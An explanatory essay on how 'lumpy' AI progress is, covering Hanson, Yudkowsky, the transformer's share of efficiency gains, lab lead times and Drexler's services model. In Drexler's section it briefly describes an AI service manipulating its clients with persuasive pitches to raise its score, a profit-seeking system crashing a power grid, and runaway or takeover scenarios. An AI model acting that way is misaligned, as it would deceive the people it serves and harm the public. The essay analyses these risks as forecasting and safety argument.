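On average, clear jumps of more than a century's progress accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. In trends that had at least one such jump, they accounted for 38%. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps this large are probably rarer in technology as a whole. These results fit Hanson's view that a few advances are very large but most progress comes from the others. Even so, Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps had turned out to be more common than she previously thought.

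Some of the jumps mattered much less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Grace found that jumps were more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and so find plenty of small ones.

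Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1986, for example, researchers discovered a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, made of an unexpected kind of ceramic. It was only slightly better than earlier materials, but it led others to try similar ceramics. The record temperature for superconductivity rose from around 30 degrees above absolute zero to over 90 the next year, and to about 125 by 1988. Because the discovery was public, many teams could take part in this rapid progress.

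Small steps can also cause a jump when a technology has to pass some threshold before it can do a task. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but at first they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so their growing speed didn't affect the record for the fastest crossing. When they had the range in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Someone could have seen the jump coming by following the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not by looking only at the record for Atlantic crossings.

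### The atomic bomb

A reader of Hanson's 2018 post offered the best-known example of a threshold, the first nuclear bomb. It depended on many small improvements, none of which produced a working bomb by itself. Together they raised the largest nuclear explosion anyone could make from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

A jump from zero isn't remarkable in itself, because every new kind of object starts there. For this reason, AI Impacts left such cases out of its earlier count of discontinuities, arguing that an important new technology should also cause a jump in some older, broader measure. The atomic bomb caused one in explosive power per unit of weight. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

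The threshold explains why this happened so suddenly, but not why the jump was so large. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump's size to the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear chain reaction is instead about the moment when a single pile of uranium goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive. An AI could pass that kind of threshold without a similarly huge jump in power.

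The bomb's advantage was also much smaller at first when measured by cost. AI Impacts estimated that an early bomb cost about $17,000 in 2014 dollars for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development costs. A ton of TNT cost about $10,000. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that nuclear bombing and firebombing were similar in cost during the Second World War, but that nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper by 1950. Even so, it mattered a great deal militarily that one aircraft could now destroy a city.

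The bomb is an exception to smooth progress, but a poor model for a local explosion, in which a small team pulls ahead after one big insight. The bomb took many advances and a state project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests the money may have come because people could see the jump coming. Such a weapon had seemed plausible to most physicists only since about 1939, and within a few years the United States was spending a noticeable share of its national income on it. If a big jump is visible in advance, a small team is unlikely to be the only one pursuing it.

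The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Commenters on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* disagreed about whether this was a decisive advantage that the country chose not to use. One thought the country had too few bombs, and that its bombers were too easy to shoot down. The same commenter noted that mass-producing the bomb took years, whereas software is trivial to copy once written. An AI project that passed a similar threshold might be able to use its advantage much sooner, if it had enough computers to run the copies.

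## How lumpy has AI progress been so far?

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with the rules of Go and no human games to learn from. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any human.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero's success was hard to reconcile with Hanson's view. Hanson expected an AI system to need a lot of accumulated knowledge about each field it worked in, and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero learned without using the human knowledge of Go built up over centuries, yet it played better than earlier versions that had used it. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them. Yudkowsky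 had expected gains this fast to come from AI that improved itself, but DeepMind's engineers achieved them by improving and simplifying the design.

Hanson thought one such event was weak evidence, though a second would count for more. Suppose advances this big come once every 20 years on average if Hanson is right, and once every four years if Yudkowsky is. The chance of at least one in a given decade is 39% if Hanson is right and 92% if Yudkowsky is, so seeing one favours Yudkowsky by a little more than 2 to 1. The chance of at least two is 9% if Hanson is right and 71% if Yudkowsky is, so a second would raise the odds to about 8 to 1.

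Hanson also saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool, like linear regression, and doubted that a few such tools would be enough for human-level AI. In *How Different AGI Software*, another response to Yudkowsky about Go programs, he accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes greatly improve one product, but he thought most innovation came from detailed practice. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, but not out of line with the previous 70 years of computing.

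Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that many of the same points applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. With a simple, standard design and a huge amount of computing power, they beat many specialised programs. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, so it is hard to count them as two big ideas. The transformer, the design they shared, is a better candidate for the second lump than either model. Google researchers published it in June 2017, four months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

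### Was GPT-4 one big idea or a hundred small ones?

In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, reviewed the 2008 debate and its sequels and scored the predictions that events had already tested. Hanson came out slightly ahead, though the reviewer said the result could range from a draw to a clear win for him, depending on which topics matter most.

Yudkowsky had underrated the importance of computing power and had expected it to be very hard for AIs to share what they learned. By 2023 developers could adapt a language model to handle images fairly easily, and could sometimes merge two related models by averaging the numbers inside them. But commenters pointed out that Hanson had made mistakes too. He had admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common knowledge by hand, but the successful systems learned from data. He had also pictured an industry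 that builds up a shared stock of parts, but developers tended to train each new model from scratch.

The reviewer and the commenters also disagreed about GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of March 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that it improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, and the reviewer thought most recent progress was like that. A commenter replied that the transformer is based on a very simple idea, and that GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with far more computing power and a lot of engineering to make it run at that size. The commenter expected someone to match GPT-4 within two or three years using very simple code and at most two new insights.

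Both descriptions may be accurate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 report on an experiment with language models, argues that work on model design mattered mainly because it let developers use more computing power. As models grow, training becomes unstable and machines run out of memory, so engineers may need to make a hundred small fixes to run one simple idea at a much larger scale.

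Yudkowsky has said that events went further in his direction than he had argued, because simple designs produced such general systems. A critic replied that the success of deep learning contradicted both men's expectations. Another commenter thought that if people still can't agree how a prediction turned out, it may never have been much of a prediction. Measurements of where the gains came from are easier to check.

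### How much came from one invention?

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a newer method needs to perform as well as an older one. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

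They started with ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They swapped one component of a small modern transformer for an older version and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to predict text equally well. They did this for five kinds of component, including the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement over a pre-transformer model, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient.

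Even with estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was under 100, far below 22,000. But some inventions might help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design for language models, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

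In both designs, the part of the error that more training can remove falls as a power of C, the computing power used for training. It falls in proportion to C^(−a) for the LSTM and C^(−b) for the transformer, where b is larger than a. An LSTM trained with C therefore does as well as a transformer trained with C/f, where f, the transformer's advantage, grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a/b is 0.7, for example, the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. A fivefold advantage then becomes 160-fold after five such increases, even without any new inventions.

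Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the computing power in use in 2023. They also included a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text, which replaced an earlier rule that favoured larger models.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
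| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. By this count, the transformer supplied nearly three-quarters of the progress in algorithms, which makes it a very large innovation lump. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the total gain is about 6.5 times larger. Even if small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues missed accounted for the whole difference, the transformer's share would still be 59%.

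These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while leading models have many billions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the paper for extending its curves across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two biggest changes still supplied most of the gain, but this check doesn't cover the possibility that the curves bend at larger sizes.

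In 2019 Hanson said that examples of lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The transformer looks like a good example. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017. The computing power behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so a project that kept the transformer to itself would have had an advantage equal to about three years of that growth. But Google's researchers published it, and other companies built their own. The size of the improvement is a serious problem for Hanson's claim that progress comes mostly from small innovations, but the transformer's spread fits his point that leaks keep projects close together.

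### Why the overall trend looks smooth

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are steady yearly rates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while their efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which counts gains from better data and later stages of training, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. A reader might infer from these rates that progress comes from a steady series of small inventions.

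But researchers often assume this smoothness in their models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated yearly efficiency gains by assuming they don't depend on a model's scale, because there wasn't enough data to test this. The Epoch AI article's author had likewise modelled progress as exponential growth that depended only on time. Fitting a smooth curve to the data produces a smooth trend even if most of the gains came from a few large inventions.

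A single invention can also produce a real, steady trend if its benefits grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same improved transformer design every year, with more computing power each time. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer because the developers haven't invented anything new. The smooth trend is therefore compatible with one big invention and steadily growing budgets, so it isn't much evidence for Hanson's many small steps.

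There is better evidence for small steps in the years after the transformer. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested publicly known model designs and collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. The researchers trained models with different combinations of the two, then compared their scores on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Much of the work on data was collecting more web pages and finding better ways to filter out the bad ones.

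This looks more like the steady accumulation Hanson expected, and it fits his belief that content matters more than architecture. But the experiment started after the transformer was already in use, so it could not measure the biggest architectural gain. Its models were also small, and careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text. It also did not cover reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers. The researchers thought this stage had produced much of the previous two years' progress.

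Spending on computing power may have mattered more than either data or design. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They separated the effects of computing power, progress shared across the industry, and each company's own methods. Computing power explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The computing power used for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress contributed only a factor of 7.5.

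They found that some companies had real secrets that got far more out of the same computing power, especially with smaller models. But these secrets contributed little to progress at the frontier, where the companies with the most computing power did best. Companies can buy computing power in small or large amounts, so growth that comes from using more of it isn't an innovation lump, although it favours whoever can afford the most.

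Computing power may have become less dominant since then. Epoch AI noted that AI had progressed for a year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of that year's Claude models had each taken fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, often far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He thought people tended to overestimate the figure.

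### Sudden rises on benchmarks

AI's scores on particular tests often rise much faster than these trends. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. At the time, people could solve all of its environments, and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

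A rise like this doesn't require a big innovation. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI with a 20% chance of a mistake at each step will finish about 1% of its tasks. If improvements halve its error rate three times, to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, the share of tasks it finishes rises to 12%, then 36%, then 60%. Each improvement cuts the error rate by the same proportion, but anyone looking only at the score would see a sudden jump.

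How lumpy progress looks also depends on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI. There is little point in writing a test that current models already pass, so scores on new tests tend to start low and then rise quickly. To find an innovation lump, researchers would have to identify a particular advance that caused a large share of the rise and check that it also improved results elsewhere.

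A broader index makes jumps in AI progress easier to identify. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may have been one in 2026. One analysis is titled *Over eight months of progress in two*, and if that is right, the model was about six months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years in its study of past technologies, though AI now improves a lot in six months.

A commenter on the analysis noted that Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, was back on the earlier trend. It was one point above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, so it was about four weeks ahead. The commenter took this as a sign that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research much.

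### How far ahead is the leader?

The gap between projects matters more to Hanson's argument than the size of any jump. If AI progress let one project keep pulling ahead of the rest, its rivals would take longer and longer to reach the same level.

The leading laboratories have stayed close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. By this measure, Google reached that level at most about seven weeks after Anthropic did.

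Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* give figures based on other tests.

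| Open-weight models | What the test measured | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall in December 2026 | General ability (Artificial Analysis) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best from the United States in December 2026 | General ability (Artificial Analysis) | 177 days |
| Average gap, September 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 4 months |
| Mozilla's estimate, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete (METR) | 4.4 months |
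| GLM-5.3, the best on this test | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The lag depends on the timing of releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because time had passed. At release, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December. These figures don't suggest that the leaders are steadily pulling away or that open-weight models are steadily catching up.

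A few months' lead may now mean a bigger difference in ability than it used to. Mozilla estimated that with a 4.4-month lead, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. AP (2026) reported in November that, according to the evaluation group METR, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the whole field has sped up that much, a four-month gap now represents as much progress as an eight-month gap did then.

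All these lags are between models that people outside the laboratories can use. Raschka warned that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival finishes and releases an equal model in July. The releases are three months apart, but the rival finished six months later. If the rival had instead finished in April and also kept its model private for three months, it would have finished three months later.

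These private models are often stronger than the public ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), published in December 2026, presented Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reported that the November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on the company's measure of general ability. OpenAI had published its own loss curve two weeks earlier, and it also included an unreleased model from November.

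Loss falls over time at both companies, but the curves are a poor guide to which company is ahead. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. It also depends on the text used to measure it, so two companies can compare their figures directly only if they use the same text.

There may also be large innovations that outsiders don't know about. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly worried that publishing the company's loss curve would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He published it anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent, according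 to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Judging by public information, Hanson was right that several projects would stay close together, but this doesn't prove he was right about why. The transformer was a large lump that spread quickly, so the gaps between projects may be small more because ideas leak between them than because each innovation is small.

### Hanson's forecast of a century

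Hanson's 2019 forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away has fared much worse. He based it partly on AI researchers' estimates of how far their own fields had come, and projected the same pace into the future. He also thought the 2010s boom looked much like earlier ones, when the latest demonstrations had impressed people just as much.

Seven years later, Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of tasks that take a person roughly 12 hours. AI still can't do every job. Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that they couldn't yet replace its staff. But it now looks very unlikely that AI will take a hundred years or more to be able to do every job.

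The mistake about timing does not refute Hanson's claim about lumpiness, but it is evidence against his picture of intelligence as thousands of separate modules. Gains in one general model can improve its performance on many tasks at once, and a forecast based on slow progress in separate fields does not account for this.

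## How does Drexler's services model spread out AI capability?

Drexler's argument doesn't assume slow AI progress, unlike Hanson's forecast of a century. In his 2019 report, Drexler predicts an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. While Yudkowsky pictured one AI improving its own design, Drexler expected the feedback to run through many separate systems, none of which has to change its own code.

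### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler describes AI research as a collection of loosely connected tasks. Different people devise training methods, write tests, design chips, and ask customers what they need, and nobody has to be good at all of these.

Drexler argues that if AI keeps advancing, it will be able to speed up or take over any human task. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI will gradually speed up or take over those too. Someone who thinks certain kinds of work will always need a person can reject the first claim, but anyone who accepts it needs a special reason to think AI research is an exception.

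Some of this had already happened when Drexler was writing. By 2017, AI programs had found designs for neural networks that worked better than those made by people. In a 2018 talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing the settings that control training would require human judgment. DeepMind researchers then published a method that did this better than people. Researchers still had to decide which kinds of design a program should search through, and Drexler expected major new ideas to come from people for some time. But automation let researchers test their ideas much faster.

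The effect of this kind of automation grows as less work remains for people. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI takes over the work an hour at a time and does its share almost instantly. When AI has taken over 50 hours, the project goes twice as fast. At 90 hours it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 hours a hundred times. Automating the first hour speeds up the project by only about 1%, but going from 98 hours to 99 doubles its speed. So research could speed up abruptly as the last hours are automated, even if AI takes over the work at a steady pace.

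Computing time probably limits the speed of AI development, though Drexler saw no obvious limit. If a project needs 100 hours of work that can be automated and ten hours of computer experiments that nobody can shorten, it takes 110 hours at first. Automation can never reduce that below ten hours, so the project can go at most 11 times as fast.

AI services can help improve one another without any program rewriting itself. Suppose a chip-design program helps engineers make a faster chip. A second company uses the chip to train a better programming assistant, and a third uses the assistant to write a new version of the chip-design program. No company owns the whole loop. Drexler thought it would be harder to build one agent that does all of this, because its builders would still have to automate every task and also make the agent run them all by itself.

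He also considered whether competition would push people out of the process. Requiring human approval of every experiment would slow research, but people can set its goals and monitor its results without taking part in each step. Drexler thought basic research could safely run this way because its products, such as algorithms and training methods, don't affect the outside world until someone builds them into an application. This argument holds only if the research systems themselves can't act on the outside world. He expected applications to need much more human involvement.

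### Building a translator and using one

Drexler's model separates developing an AI system from the work the finished system does. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to know how to build a better translator, however much it knows about the world.

Drexler used Google's translation research as an example. In 2016 Google's researchers trained one neural network on 12 language pairs, using no more parameters than their model for a single pair. The network represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning as well as vocabulary. The researchers didn't have to write a formal definition of translation, because the training examples and the scoring method made the task clear enough. The finished network took in text and produced text, while the developers kept all the machinery for training it.

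This separation can seem strange because people learn while they work. Drexler asked readers to imagine a brilliant scientist who takes a drug that blocks new long-term memories. The scientist could still solve hard problems, so being able to do something is different from being able to learn it. A software company can therefore train a system, test it, and release a version that stays the same until the next update.

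Learning in one place also has a large practical advantage. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in every million miles of driving. A car that travels 30 miles a day will meet it about once every 91 years, but a company with 100,000 such cars will see it about three times a day. The company can use those cases to train a much better driving system than any car could develop from its own experience, and then send that system to every car.

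With this arrangement, no single car gets far ahead of the others, but one company might get far ahead of its competitors. A company with a million cars gathers experience ten times as fast as one with 100,000. Separating development from use therefore spreads ability across many copies of a system, but not necessarily across many developers.

### Broad ability from narrower parts

A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has to see the road, plan a route, understand speech and hold a conversation. Drexler expected developers to build such a car by combining parts that already do these jobs. Engineers usually start with the parts, and he thought people often went wrong by starting with an imaginary all-purpose mind and asking how to divide it up.

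One reason to combine parts is that a system can learn a skill best where it gets the most practice. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a self-driving car trained only on road traffic may see too few cases to learn what they do. Children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a component that has learned about their behaviour from many settings could help the car and other products.

Drexler also pointed to how people organise work. A company that runs a chemical plant needs chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and people who deal with customers. Most of what each group knows is of little use to the others, so they can train separately and work at the same time. Managers have to coordinate them, but don't need to know everything the chemists and accountants know.

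AI systems can develop a similar division of labour during training. Drexler described a Google translation system with thousands of small networks called experts, all built to the same design. Another part of the system chose a few experts to process each fragment of a sentence. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of language, although nobody had assigned them those roles.

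This is good evidence that specialisation is useful, but it doesn't show that separate products would work better than one. One company trained all the experts together as a single system, so translation could still be what Hanson calls a task lump.

### A request for a vehicle part

Drexler sketched how a set of services might handle an engineering job. Suppose a van manufacturer wants a lighter suspension arm, the part that connects a wheel to the frame.

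The engineers first explain what they want to a service that interprets ordinary language, sketches and references to earlier designs. It prompts them for anything they have left out, such as how much weight the van will carry. Another service turns the answers into exact requirements, such as that the arm must weigh less than 3 kilograms and survive a million heavy jolts.

A design service then proposes shapes, perhaps starting from a library of earlier parts. A simulator calculates where each shape would bend or crack, and the design service uses the results to improve its proposals. Other services can check the most promising designs for mistakes. Drexler wanted these critics to be independent of the designers, with different information and competing aims, so that they would be less likely to hide one another's errors.

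Suppose three designs pass. One weighs 2.0 kilograms and costs $40, another weighs 2.6 kilograms and costs $25, and the last weighs 2.7 kilograms and costs $45. The last is heavier and more expensive than both others, so the service can drop it if weight and cost are all that matter. Whether saving 0.6 kilograms is worth $15 depends on what the manufacturer wants, so the engineers choose between the remaining two. Drexler saw this human choice as part of the job, since the work is meant to give people something they want.

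The service may have a reason to influence that choice, depending on how its developers score it. Suppose they multiply the value of a design by the chance that the engineers will accept it. A design worth 100 points with a 50% chance of acceptance scores 50. A misleading sales pitch that raises the chance to 90% would increase the score to 90 without improving the design. Drexler's solution was to score advice by how good the result would be if the client followed it. The design then scores 100 with or without the sales pitch. He warned that competition could still favour persuasive systems, because developers may attract more customers with advice that people like than with advice that helps them.

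After the manufacturer starts using the new arm, mechanics report any cracks. The developers add these reports to data from other vehicles, train a better simulator, test it and release it as an update. This improves the service for the next customer, although the developers never gave the design system the task of improving itself.

### How a request finds a service

A system with thousands of services needs a way to choose which ones should work on a request. Drexler suggested a method that neural networks already use to find related images, texts and products. The system represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. It learns to give similar items similar vectors, so it can find matches by looking for nearby vectors.

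A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors of length one, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers for each item, but this example uses three, which represent how much a task involves language, images and mechanics. A request to find cracks in photographs of a suspension arm might have the vector (0, 0.8, 0.6).

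| Service | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Translating manuals | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Calculating the strength of gears | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Recognising faces | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Finding faults in photographs of welds | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |

The system would send the request to the service that inspects welds. If that service didn't exist, the closest match would be face recognition, which would be useless for finding cracks. So the system also needs a way to check that a service can do the job.

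Drexler compared services to tiles that cover the space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can yet do. When a request falls into a gap, a development service could train a new system to fill it. If that fails, a broader and more expensive research service could try new designs and training methods. The first customer with an unusual request may have to wait and pay for this work, but later customers can use the result.

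Searching a huge catalogue of services would probably not be a problem. Drexler cited a method that finds the 100 closest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and Alibaba was using it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But predicting whether an AI system can do an unfamiliar job is harder than recommending a product. Drexler presented the method as a promising idea to test, and thought the picture of tiles would be useful even if another method worked better.

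### What would an AGI agent add?

A single AGI agent might also be able to design the suspension arm, translate its manual and drive the van. Drexler doubted that such an agent would give customers much that services couldn't.

In the usual story of a runaway AI, a system becomes very good at improving AI before it becomes good enough at strategy to threaten the world. Drexler argues that its developers would therefore have a very good tool for building AI before anyone had a dangerous agent. They could use it to make better translators, design programs and research tools. They could also use it to build an all-purpose agent, but they would already have most of what they might want from one.

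Drexler also argued that no single job needs every ability. A customer who wants something new needs access to a system that can build it, and a comprehensive set of services includes one. In his 2018 talk, he said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

This makes part of the argument true by definition. If the services can do everything, an agent can't do more. Drexler wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as unworkable. But the definition doesn't settle whether many services would do the work as well and as cheaply as one agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build it. Drexler conceded in his 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that language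 models had significantly weakened his argument that an all-purpose system would be more complex.

Drexler thought competition between services would also keep them focused on their jobs. If two translation services are equally good but one spends half its computing time on something else, developers will choose the other. He wrote that well-optimised parts of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Competition works best for this when jobs have a clear end. It offers little protection if someone tells a system to make as much money as possible, because planning to gain power could then help with the job. In Drexler's example, such a system with free access to the internet might crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices.

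Drexler expected someone to build an AGI agent unless it was prevented, because so many people want to build one and advanced services would make it easier. He hoped that by then people would have services good enough to help them control such agents.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Drexler said his model is partly a description of where AI is going and partly advice about where it should go. Companies were already selling AI that did particular jobs and using AI to help develop more AI, and he expected both trends to continue until AI services could do nearly everything. He advised developers to keep building systems with limited tasks, test them separately and have them check one another's work.

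Drexler considered it fortunate that his forecast and his advice agree, since developers are more likely to follow safety rules that fit what they already do. If companies start to build general agents because they work or sell better, his forecast will be wrong, but his advice may still be good. Services may also be dangerous even if companies sell nothing else, as he forecast. He warned that criminals could use them, and that services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody had intended to build.

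### Do the discoveries have to be small?

The model depends much less on the size of innovations than Hanson's argument does, though Drexler did lean towards gradual progress. He thought AI research could become fully automated without any sudden jump in technology, and that smaller surprises usually come before very large ones. For example, AI programs could read handwritten digits before they could recognise objects in photographs, and could recognise objects before they could steer cars. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the large effect of "slightly new ideas that play well together".

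But the model could still hold after a huge discovery, since one breakthrough can improve many separate services. Drexler made a similar point about the breakthrough that many people expected to produce an AGI agent. If such a breakthrough came, developers could use it to build services instead.

The model depends on separate systems being able to share the work of developing AI. Choosing training data, designing a network and testing the result might be so closely connected that one system has to do them all. AI research would then be a task lump, even if every discovery in it were small. Drexler's evidence against this is that researchers in many organisations already divide the work. But people have little choice, because nobody can learn the whole field in one lifetime. An AI system that could learn all of it might have less reason to divide the work.

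## How large would individual AI services be?

In his February 2019 response to Drexler, Hanson argued that the size of AI services would depend on efficiency. In his view, companies would build large services only if splitting the work among smaller ones cost much more. Economists have studied a similar question about firms for decades, and Hanson thought people who worry about AI were ignoring that research.

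### The fear of giant firms

*How Lumpy AI Services?* begins with Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who expected capitalism to make workers poorer and firms larger. One monopolist would dominate each industry, and the monopolists would merge into a few firms that ran almost everything. Hanson compared this prediction to the belief that wars naturally end with one empire ruling the world, and to the fear that a few powerful AI agents would take over.

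People worry less about an economy of small firms than about one with a few giants, which could make secret deals. Outsiders can see more of what small firms do, and competition limits how badly they can behave. Small AI services are reassuring for a similar reason, and each one also has too narrow a job to gain much from taking over the world.

Drexler's critics agreed with him that people can check what passes between services more easily than what happens inside one. But they expected efficiency to create large task lumps, which would hide a wide range of work inside a single system. Hanson thought their argument matched one standard reason to expect big firms, which is that they may produce things more cheaply.

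Hanson wrote that most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. In the comments, he granted that firms were modestly more concentrated than in 1960, and explained that he had meant to compare 1890 with 1960. A modest rise is far from what Marx and Engels predicted. But computers and software spread after 1960, so Hanson's comparison leaves out the period most relevant to AI.

### Make or buy

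A bakery can mill its own flour or buy it from a mill. Economists call this choice "make or buy", and a firm that makes more of what it needs will be larger.

In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if markets work so well. He answered that using a market costs something. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the delivery. A manager can avoid much of this by giving instructions to employees, but managers make more mistakes as they direct more work. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from someone else.

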